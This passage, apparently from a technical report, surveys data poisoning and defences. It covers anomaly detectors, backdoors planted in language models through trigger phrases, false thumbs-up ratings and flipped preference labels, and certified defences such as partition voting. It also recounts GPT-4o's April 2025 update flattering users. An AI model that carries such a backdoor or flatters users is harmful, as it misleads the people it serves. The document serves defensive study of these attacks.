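For example, suppose a hundred readings each lie 1 unit from the average in some direction, so their variance is 1. If an attacker adds ten readings that lie 10 units away, the variance rises to 10, and PCA is now much more likely to treat this direction as normal. But the median distance from the average is still 1, so the results of a method based on medians would hardly change. This protection weakens when the attacker changes most readings slightly instead of a few greatly, and it fails once the attacker supplies more than half of them.

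Each kind of detector needs its own analysis. The doctoral dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many poisoned events an attacker needs against three other common methods, and compares them with results on standard test data. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) considers intrusion detectors that retrain on labelled traffic. The attacker contributes correctly labelled examples to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that later makes the model misjudge an attack. A limit on how far the average moves might not stop this, because the rest of the model can stay almost the same.

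### The price of a fixed reference point

As with the capped prior, only a limit on the total shift from a fixed reference point bounds the drift of a detector that retrains on traffic it has accepted. A limit on each step slows an attack, which leaves more time to notice it. If the system automatically reset the reference point to its current state every 60 days, an attacker facing a total limit of 1 and a daily limit of 0.05 could still reach a shift of 3 on day 140.

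An attacker can also shift a reference made up of recent models. Kloft and Laskov discuss a defence that trains many small models on different parts of past data and discards new events that some of them classify as abnormal. An attacker who knows these models can send events that all of them accept. Those events help train the next model, which becomes part of the defence.

A store of harmless past events, like the one in Dey and colleagues' system, could also anchor a detector. The system can replay these events during training or use them to rebuild its models. However, it fills the store with random samples of events with low anomaly scores, and a slow attacker's events have low scores too. The store could serve as a fixed reference only if the owners checked and froze part of it.

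Kloft and Laskov's theorem shows how much such a store could help. Suppose that a share φ of the training data always comes from frozen events whose average is the original centre, and that the detector learns from them even if they fall outside the current radius. An attacker who controls all the live traffic then supplies a share of only 1 − φ, and can move the centre by at most (1 − φ)/φ on average. But the store also holds the centre back when ordinary behaviour really changes:

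| Training data from the frozen store | Farthest average displacement, in radii | Part of a real, gradual change that the centre follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

The share would have to be about 95% to stop all twenty exploits in the web experiment even when the attacker controls all live traffic, and the detector would then barely learn.

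A detector that never retrains can also fail. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended*, which studies detectors for industrial control systems, cites an experiment with two data sets recorded on the same test installation at different times. Conditions had changed so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data could be useless on the newer data.

A total limit has a similar drawback. If an alert rule becomes almost worthless, its prior stops at the limit, as it did for the badly written login rule, and can't move past it until somebody moves the reference point.

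Retraining on accepted traffic is also poor at following sudden changes. If a new backup schedule raises the server's hourly uploads from 100 to 250 megabytes overnight, the detector rejects all the new uploads, so it never learns from them. An analyst has to tell the system that the new level is normal. A slow attack can shift the reference point without an analyst's approval, so the absence of alerts is a bad reason to move it. Whoever approves a move should test the new model on trusted cases and compare it with the oldest reference as well as the latest, since a patient attacker can make each move look small.

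## Chatbots trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and their developers may use the clicks to make well-rated answers more common. As with spam reports, anyone with an account can submit ratings. But a spam report affects only how a filter sorts mail, while these ratings change the model that writes the answers, so a false rating can alter answers to questions the attacker never asked.

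### How ratings change the model

Preference training starts from a model that can already answer questions, called the reference model. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a separate reward model to score answers the way people would. They then train the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × average divergence from the reference model

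The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure that Reznik used for mismatched data, applied here to the new and old models' answers to the same prompt. The factor β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Two newer methods don't use a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers that people compared. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains it on single answers that people rated good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both methods measure how much more likely the chatbot is than the reference model to give an answer, and both use β to limit the difference.

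This restraint is not a cap. Suppose that the model has only two possible answers to a question, one true and one false. The RLHF objective is then highest when

new log-odds of the false answer = old log-odds + (reward of the false answer − reward of the true one)/β

If the reference model gives the false answer 1% of the time, the log-odds of that answer are −4.60. If false ratings lead the reward model to score it 0.5 higher than the true one, then with β = 0.1 the log-odds rise by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the chatbot gives the false answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.5, it gives the false answer 2.7% of the time, but a large enough difference in reward would make that answer common even then. A high β also weakens everything the model learns from honest ratings.

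The change also barely affects the average. Going from 1% to 60% is a divergence of 2.1 on that question, but if the question makes up one prompt in 10,000, the average rises by just 0.0002. A slight change of style that added 0.05 on every prompt would raise the average more than 200 times as much. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves overall but still allows a large change on one chosen topic.

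The formula is only a guide, because real training usually stops short of this optimum and training on one question also changes the answers to others. Experiments have still found an effect in the direction it predicts. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 2 became easier to poison as they lowered β.

### An attacker with only prompts and ratings

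*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has only an ordinary user's account. The attacker chooses the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes every answer. The attacker can't reward a false claim that the model never makes, and a thumbs up teaches the model little if it already makes the claim every time. The attacker therefore words the prompts so that the model gives the false answer some of the time, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down.

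Suitable answers were easy to get. In separate tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. Among smaller open models, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B 68%.

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The standard training set had 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers generated the attacker's examples with a program instead of submitting ratings to a working chatbot. After training, they questioned the model without the attacker's special wording:

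| What the attacker taught | Training | Poisoned examples | Test | False or insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 65%, up from 5% |
| The same | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 11% |
| The same | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open question | 5% |
| The same | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |
| False financial news | KTO | 100 added to 10,000 | Choice of two answers | 73%, up from 34% |
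| Insecure program code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 53% |
| The same | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open question | 60% |

In all these settings, the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

A model that guessed on the multiple-choice questions would pick the false answer half the time. A simpler version of the attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim about the animal from 5% to 51%. This large increase shows that the model stopped favoring the true answer, but not that it consistently favored the false one. Even 65% is only moderately above guessing.

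The attack had much less effect when the model answered freely. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. Half of a set of 10,000 examples had to be poisoned before 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim. An attacker would rarely control half of a large chatbot's ratings.

The results under DPO were also weak. Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to those under KTO, which seems to overstate them. Their wording does not make fully clear whether 11% is the new rate or the increase, but either would be far below the 65% under KTO. The vulnerability may therefore depend a good deal on the training method, and they tried only two.

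For comparison, the researchers gave themselves access to the training data and paired plain questions with false answers. The model then chose the false claim 97% of the time and stated it in 93% of open answers. Preference training can thus teach a model new "facts", but an ordinary user's limited access makes this harder. The model seems to learn the false answer mainly in the context of the attacker's unusual prompts.

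Insecure code was the exception, with a strong effect on open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new claim. The model learned to write programs that don't check the identity of the server they connect to. A programmer could easily overlook the missing check because the programs still run.

The experiments did not test any defences, such as a limit on ratings per account. If the developers had counted at most five ratings from each account, the attacker in the financial news test would have needed twenty accounts instead of one. Developers could also discard ratings of answers whose content the user dictated, since these ratings carry little information about how well the model answers by itself. It is unknown how well either measure would work, and commercial chatbots may already use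 similar ones.

### Why percentages are a poor measure

In the financial news test, Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. They suggest that this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most clean ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

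Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a simple kind of backdoor.

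The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. These results suggest that the attack does not get harder as models and their training data grow, as it would if an attacker had to supply a fixed percentage of the data.

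Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. In one experiment, a trigger made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, regardless of how many clean ones there were. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. Formulas fitted to the fine-tuning results imply that an attacker needs only three to five more poisoned examples when the data grows a hundredfold, although the researchers warn that other formulas might fit too.

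This matters for the design of caps. Bursztein recommended preventing any small group from supplying a large part of the training data, but a group that supplies a tiny part may be dangerous if the data set is big enough. The table compares a limit of 0.1% of all ratings with a limit of 50 ratings:

| Ratings used in one round of training | Allowed under a 0.1% limit | Allowed under a limit of 50 |
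|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 |

If an attack takes 100 false ratings, the percentage limit stops it only while the system has fewer than 100,000 ratings. The fixed limit works at any size, as long as the attacker can't get around it with more accounts. The percentage limit is stricter for small data sets, so designers could apply whichever limit is lower.

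Developers would have to find the right number by experiment, because it depends on how the model trains. When Souly and colleagues cut the size of each training step to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A developer could plant known false ratings in a copy of the data, train a test model on it and add more until the model's answers changed.

The pretraining results do not apply directly to thumbs ratings, because an attacker who poisons pretraining publishes whole documents on the web, where a developer may collect them, while a user who only rates answers can't introduce text that the model won't produce. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks also used complete answers, so the evidence that a constant number of *ratings* is enough comes mainly from Hillel and colleagues' test with up to 10,000 clean examples.

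Poisoned feedback reaches the model late in its training, possibly in the last stage before release, so a backdoor it creates has less later training to survive than one from pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened the backdoors they had planted, and that 50 to 100 correct examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour greatly reduced the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

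A security team that fine-tunes a model on analysts' verdicts has a similar problem, and an attacker can supply the labels directly. In an experiment on poisoning an alert filter, *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* added 100 malicious alerts from one user, all labelled benign, to 1,000 correctly labelled alerts. Two models fine-tuned on this data then dismissed every malicious alert from that user in the test.

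That result is less clear than it looks. After training on clean data, one of the models already dismissed 71% of these alerts, and the other dismissed 20%. Both poisoned models classified 82.7% of the alerts in the general test correctly, but 85% of the original alerts were benign, so a model that dismissed everything would have done slightly better. The poisoning may have made the models more likely to dismiss alerts in general, not only those from the chosen user. The alerts were also synthetic and very simple.

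### Choosing which preferences to reverse

Someone who works for a company that labels training data may be able to reverse existing judgements, which gives them more influence than a user has. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this with 42,537 pairs of answers in which people had marked the less harmful one. Their attacker swapped the labels on some pairs and added a trigger to the prompts, so that the model would give harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared.

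The choice of pairs made a great difference. The attacker first trained a model on the clean data, then picked the pairs in which this model most strongly favoured the correct answer. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. For a Llama 2 model after five passes through the data, the average ratings were:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen by the attacker |
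|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

Poisoning about 212 well-chosen pairs, or 0.5% of the data, had as much effect as poisoning about 1,700 random ones, or 4%. In earlier work on RLHF with a reward model, the attacker also had to poison about 4%. Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Even with chosen pairs, the attacker had to poison 25% of the data to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random.

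The attacker has to know the data and have a model close to the target. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma. This limits outsiders, but an insider might have both the knowledge and the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned pairs with methods for detecting unusual data, which had worked for images but failed here.

Later research has tried to calculate the smallest number of false labels an attacker needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a program that takes a poisoned data set and finds another that produces the same reward model with fewer reversed labels. Counting the labels reversed in known attacks could therefore overstate how many an attacker needs.

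Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for a simplified kind of model, in which fixed features of an answer determine its score. In such a model, reversing comparison i always changes the pull of the training data on the model's parameters by the same vector, vᵢ. Now imagine that the model has already reached the state the attacker wants, and let g be the pull that the honest data would exert on it there. To keep the model in that state, the attacker must find comparisons for which

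sum of the vᵢ = −g

No vᵢ is longer than 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) reversals. If g has length 20 and β is 0.1, for example, that is 100. (A small β does not by itself make the attack harder, because β also scales the pull of the honest data.)

The formula helps to explain why two findings appear to conflict. According to Yang, Xu and Lai, Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add to steer a model towards a chosen policy grows in proportion to the original data. Souly and colleagues found that the number hardly grows at all. In the formula, doubling the honest comparisons that contradict the attacker roughly doubles g, while adding comparisons on unrelated subjects leaves it unchanged. More data therefore protects a model only on the subjects that the data covers, and no honest data covers a hidden trigger or an invented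 animal. Similarly, an attacker could barely change the score that SpamBayes gave to a word that was already common in legitimate mail.

Finding the best set of comparisons to reverse is computationally hard in general, so the paper offers two approximate methods. In a test on 50 comparisons from a public collection, both found the seven reversals the researchers had used to define the target. The faster method took about a seventh of a millisecond. These results are encouraging for an attacker, though seven out of 50 is a large share and the researchers had built the test so that a solution existed. They also derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed.

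Defences have received less attention. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) describes a gap in research on protecting this kind of training against deliberate attacks, especially targeted ones, and proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of reversed labels.

### When honest ratings count too much

User ratings can also make a chatbot worse without any attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

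OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and that the signals' relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also mentioned changes to memory and fresher data, so the ratings were probably not the only cause.

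An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favours the honest answer at weights up to 44% and the flattering one above that. The users' opinions are the same in every row.

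A cap would help here as it did with the alert score. If users' ratings can add or subtract at most C from an answer's total reward, they can reverse the order of two answers only when the main signal scores them less than 2C apart. Before training, the developers could look at pairs of answers near that limit and decide whether they would accept a reversal. Per-account limits and accuracy weights would not have helped, because the ratings came from many people who honestly liked the answers.

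OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Most evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old model. These users seemed to like the new model, unsurprisingly, because its training had rewarded answers that users liked.

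Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

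OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to give more weight to expert testers, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when users' ratings were good. These measures could also catch deliberate poisoning that changed the model's general manner. They would be much less likely to catch a false claim about one company or a flaw in one kind of code, because a tester would have to ask about that particular company or kind of code.

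The promised changes do not include a limit on how many ratings count from one account or a filter for dishonest ratings. That is understandable because the incident involved no attacker, and a company may prefer to keep such defences secret. Hillel and colleagues say they contacted major providers about their attack but do not report what the providers did.

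## Certificates: what can be proved about a limited number of false labels

The attacks on chatbots show how many false examples one method needs, but another attacker may find a method that needs fewer. A certificate is a proof that no attack that changes k or fewer training labels can change a given prediction. The capped alert score has a simple certificate, since no number of false verdicts can hide an alert whose evidence is far enough above the threshold. For more complicated learners, researchers have had to design the training method so that such a proof is possible.

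A certificate applies to a single prediction. Most earlier guarantees concerned average accuracy, and Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that these still let a determined attacker change the prediction on a chosen case. The system's owners calculate certificates from the data they have, which may already contain false labels. If no more than k of those labels are false, training on the correct labels would have produced the same prediction.

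### Separate models that vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models that share no data:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training record to one of a number of groups, using nothing but the record itself. For an image, the formula adds up the pixel values, divides by the number of groups and takes the remainder.
2. The system trains a separate model on each group. It fixes the order of the records and the random seed, so that the same data always produce the same model.
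3. Every model votes on the new case, and the label with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing a record changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose that 100 models vote on an alert, 70 for "malicious" and 30 for "benign". Each model that switches sides reduces the lead by two. After 19 switches the vote is 51 to 49, so an attacker who adds or removes a total of 19 records can't reverse the result. A twentieth could produce a tie, which a fixed rule decides. In general,

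certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down

with one vote taken off the lead first if the runner-up would win a tie.

The proof depends on the first step, because if the system assigned records to groups in order of arrival, one extra record could move all the later ones into different groups and change every vote.

Relabelling a record counts as removing it and adding another, so the 70–30 vote withstands only nine changed labels. Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can change only labels. It assigns records to groups without using their labels, so a changed label affects only one vote. Each model learns from all the records but uses only the labels in its own group.

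They tested both versions on 60,000 handwritten digits, 50,000 photos of ten kinds of object and 39,209 German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of changes (records added or removed, or labels changed) at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified:

| Images | Attacker can change | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
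|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Whole records | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | Whole records | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Digits | Labels only | 3,000 | 58% | 94% | 645 |
| Objects | Whole records | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Objects | Whole records | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Objects | Labels only | 1,000 | 76% | 89% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Whole records | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | Whole records | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
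| Traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 84% | 96% | 176 |

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so using more models allows larger certificates but leaves each model with less training data. In a test with 43 kinds of traffic sign and 100 models, each model had only about nine examples of each kind, and both the accuracy and the certificates fell sharply.

Dividing the verdicts among many models would be a serious problem in alert triage because true attacks are rare. If 100,000 past verdicts include ten true attacks and the system divides them among 100 models, at least 90 models will have no attacks in their training data, and they will outvote the others. Designers could give every model the same trusted set of confirmed attacks in addition to its own share of the verdicts. The certificate would still hold as long as the attacker can't alter that set.

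Someone who steals one analyst's account can also enter far more than 19 verdicts. To limit the damage, designers could group verdicts by account instead of assigning each one to a group separately. Each account would then affect only one vote, however many verdicts it submitted. A SOC with twenty analysts could train twenty models, and a vote of 16 to 4 would withstand five dishonest accounts, but each model would learn from only one analyst's work.

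*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes several related methods. In bagging, for example, the models train on random samples that can overlap, and the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the attacker's trigger would not fool the same models trained on clean data.

### Voting over randomly flipped labels

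Rosenfeld and colleagues use the whole dataset and vote over different versions of its labels. Conceptually, their method flips each training label at random with probability q, trains a model on the result and uses it to classify the new case. After many repetitions, the method returns the most common answer. A few false labels change the vote little, because random flipping would often have changed those labels anyway.

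Suppose that there are two possible labels and that the winner gets a share p of the votes. Nobody can then reverse the result by changing r labels, as long as

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × ln((1 − q)/q))

For two values of q, the formula gives these certificates:

| Winner's share of the votes | Certificate at q = 0.1 | Certificate at q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 19 |
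| 99.9999% | 3 | 76 |

Flipping more labels at random gives a larger certificate for the same vote. But at q = 0.4, two labels in five are wrong in every run, so the models will rarely agree by such a margin except on easy cases. A more laborious calculation certifies about twice as many label changes.

Training thousands of models for each prediction would take too long. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear model on fixed features, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. They can then calculate a guaranteed minimum for p without random trials.

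The experiment used photos of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training images. Against an undefended model, an attacker could change the classification of more than 99% of the test images by flipping at most 23 labels, chosen separately for each image. The defended model classified 81.3% of the test images correctly with a certificate that 23 flips could not change the answer. It used q = 0.0001, so most runs would flip no labels at all. By the formula, a certificate of 23 then requires the losing answer to get less than one vote in 10¹⁸⁴, which can be established by calculation but not by sampling.

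On the photos of ten kinds of object, half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 175 changed labels, compared with 392 in Levine and Feizi's later test. Smoothing also made the model less accurate. The smoothed model told the digit 1 from the digit 7 with 94.5% accuracy, while an undefended model reached 99.1%, so smoothing led to about six times as many mistakes.

Levine and Feizi reached 95.5% on the same two digits, and every correct answer withstood changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (46%). This is probably because their model could already separate the two shapes without labels and needed them only to learn which was which.

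### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect personal data. A differentially private learner adds random noise to the finished model or to the function it minimises during training, so that the result reveals little about any one record. Formally, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy.

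*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the same property as a defence. If one record changes a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, then k records change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). Suppose that ε = 0.1 and that a learner trained on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misses a certain attack. Ten false records can multiply that chance by at most e, or about 2.7, which raises it to 2.7%. The limit is 10% for 23 false records and 99% for 46, so by then the guarantee gives almost no protection.

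This guarantee limits how much the probability of an outcome can change, but a particular prediction could still change. It also needs a cap on the number of verdicts counted from each account. Without one, the 950 verdicts from the stolen account in the login example could change a probability by a factor of up to e⁹⁵. With a cap of five, each account can change a probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65.

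A weaker form of differential privacy allows a small extra change, δ, in each probability. If an attack might have failed on clean data, the strict form guarantees that no number of false records can make it certain to succeed, but the weaker form gives no such guarantee.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners. In one test, a learner with ε = 1 predicted the quality of 1,598 red wines. They altered 100 records, 6.3% of the data, and pushed the prediction for a poor wine towards a high score. The theoretical limit gave no useful protection here, since it allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰. In all their tests, the attacks did less damage than the theory permits, so either the limit is too pessimistic or better attacks exist.

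### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison any defence could withstand. Suppose that the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given case reliably, and that N examples are available. Their conjecture is that

most poisoned examples any learner can tolerate = Θ(N/n)

The symbol Θ means that the limit equals N/n up to a constant factor, which the conjecture doesn't specify. An attacker who exceeds the limit can reduce the learner to guessing if they know what clean data look like and can both add and remove examples.

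With N = 10,000 and n = 50, the limit is on the order of 200. With that many poisoned examples, a sample of 50 contains one on average, so the learner can hardly find enough clean data to learn from. Partition aggregation comes fairly close to this limit. If it trained 200 models on 50 examples each, and 160 voted for the right answer and 40 for the wrong one, the certificate would be at least 59. If the conjecture is true, and the models in partition aggregation learn as efficiently as possible, no method can improve on partition aggregation by more than a constant factor.

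Models that learn well from fewer examples should therefore make the vote harder to poison. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on automatically altered copies of their images, which helped them learn from fewer originals. The vote could then use more models without losing accuracy, and it withstood about twice as much poison on the object photos and more than three times as much on the traffic signs.

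They give proofs for three simplified problems:

- The learner can already group similar cases perfectly and only has to find out which label belongs to which group.
- The cases have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise the label of each one.
- Each label produces a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, and the learner has to find the nearest centre.

The general statement remains a conjecture, though a broader argument supports it. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most δ between two possible sources of data. Wang and colleagues prove that telling the sources apart takes at least about 1/δ clean examples, and that an attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing an average of δN examples.

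That is not enough for a proof, because a learner may need many more than 1/δ examples. If honest analysts call a kind of alert benign 51% of the time, a learner needs about 1,100 verdicts to have a 75% chance of finding the majority. With a million verdicts, N/n is about 900, but an attacker has to change 10,000 of them to produce a tie. The conjecture seems too pessimistic when the majority is this narrow.

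The memorisation problem may be the most relevant to security work. If 10,000 verdicts cover 5,000 unrelated kinds of alert, each kind has two verdicts on average, and a couple of false ones are enough to change the answer. A million more verdicts on other kinds of alert would not help. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs barely grows with the amount of clean data.

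### Learning from one or two corrections

Analysts would like to explain only once or twice that an outside address belongs to the backup provider, so n in the conjecture is 1 or 2. A new kind of alert has only one or two relevant verdicts, so N is just as small, and the small n does not raise the limit N/n above about one.

A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion without the conjecture. If two honest dismissals are enough to make the system close an alert, two false ones are also enough, because the system receives the same data in both cases. No learning method can accept honest corrections faster than false ones unless it has other information, such as who sent them.

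A certificate has a drawback similar to that of the Influence Limiter, which has to discard information from honest newcomers. If 19 false corrections can't change the outcome of the 70–30 vote, 19 true ones can't either. An analyst who knows that the alert is harmless would have to enter at least 20 corrections before the system classified it that way.

Designers who want fast learning can limit where a correction applies. A mail filter can learn from a single click if the change affects only that user's mailbox. A SOC could let one verdict move an alert down the queue at once, but require a second person's approval before the system closes similar alerts.

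### Preference learning with a known number of flips

In preference training, where people compare two answers, a false label reverses a comparison. Three papers from 2026 prove limits on the damage from such reversals, and all three require developers to supply an upper limit on the amount of false data.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses the same simplified model as Yang, Xu and Lai, in which reversing a given comparison always changes the gradient of the training loss by the same vector. Developers can calculate the length of this vector for every comparison before training, without knowing which labels are false. Given a limit of K reversals, Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the longest vectors, while Soft-Trim-K reduces their weight instead.

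For example, suppose that there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 100. Reversing any of the 100 most influential comparisons shifts the total pull by 0.2, and reversing any other shifts it by 0.05. The paper's formulas then give these limits on how far the average pull can move:

| | Ordinary training | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the attack | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| Effect of deleting comparisons | 0 | 0.0025 |
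| Total | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |

Trim-K cuts the attacker's influence to a quarter, but it may distort training more than the attack would have. The actual distortion can be much smaller than 0.0025, so Trim-K may still be worthwhile. However, these limits alone don't prove that it is better than ordinary training. In experiments on three public collections of preferences, deletion helped most when the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons.

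Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that learns from one comparison at a time while in use. The attacker sees each honest answer and may reverse at most C out of T. A false label does the most harm where the system knows least, so their method gives less weight to comparisons of that kind, and it sets the weight before the label arrives. The total loss from poor decisions then grows no faster than

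(d/κ) × √(T/α) + (d/κ) × C/α

apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features, κ measures how strongly the comparisons reflect real differences in quality, and α is the share of worst outcomes that the system tries to improve. The first term is the cost of learning even from honest answers, and the second is the cost of the attack.

The two terms are equal when the number of reversals, C, is √(αT). With T = 10,000 comparisons and constants ignored, about 100 reversals would add as much loss as ordinary learning if all outcomes count equally (α = 1), and about 32 would if only the worst tenth count (α = 0.1).

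*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies several agents that learn from stored preferences, a fixed share of which may be false. If the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour, the error grows almost in proportion to the false share. If they cover only the best joint strategy and what happens when one agent departs from it, the error grows with the square root of that share. The square root of 1% is 10%, so gaps in the data can make the same attack much more harmful.

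In practice, nobody knows how many labels are false. If developers set the limit too low, the guarantee no longer applies. If they set it too high, Trim-K deletes good comparisons, and Ni and Lai's guaranteed loss increases. Partition aggregation and label smoothing don't need this limit because they calculate a separate certificate for each prediction, but developers still have to choose the number of models or the value of q.

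A per-account cap can make the estimate easier, because the developers then need to estimate only how many accounts an attacker could control.

### Certified but wrong

A certificate shows that a limited number of false labels would not change an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a model can withstand any number of false labels if it always gives the same answer. A triage system that closes every alert would therefore keep its misleadingly high accuracy under any amount of poisoning, so a SOC would have to measure certified accuracy separately on confirmed attacks.

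Certificates also offer limited protection against misleading examples that are correctly labeled. An intruder who spends several weeks on harmless copying adds new records, and analysts label them correctly. Partition aggregation counts each record as one insertion, so 19 of them cannot change the result of the 70–30 vote, but the intruder could easily trigger hundreds.

Certificates for changed labels fit this attack even less well. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that altering an example until it no longer matches its label is equivalent to changing the label, but their calculation assumes a fixed number of examples, and the intruder adds more. In Levine and Feizi's labels-only version, a single new record can shift others into different groups, because the system sorts all the records before dividing them up.

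If an attacker exceeds the limit, the certificate can protect the false answer. Suppose the 950 false verdicts in the login example reach all 100 models, and every model then votes to close the alert. The certificate is then at least 49, the most that 100 models can guarantee regardless of how they break ties. Honest analysts would have to enter at least 50 corrections to reverse the prediction.

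## Auditing corrections and undoing the false ones

Honest analysts can't reverse a poisoned prediction until someone notices that it is wrong. In alert triage, that rarely happens by itself because people seldom reopen closed alerts.

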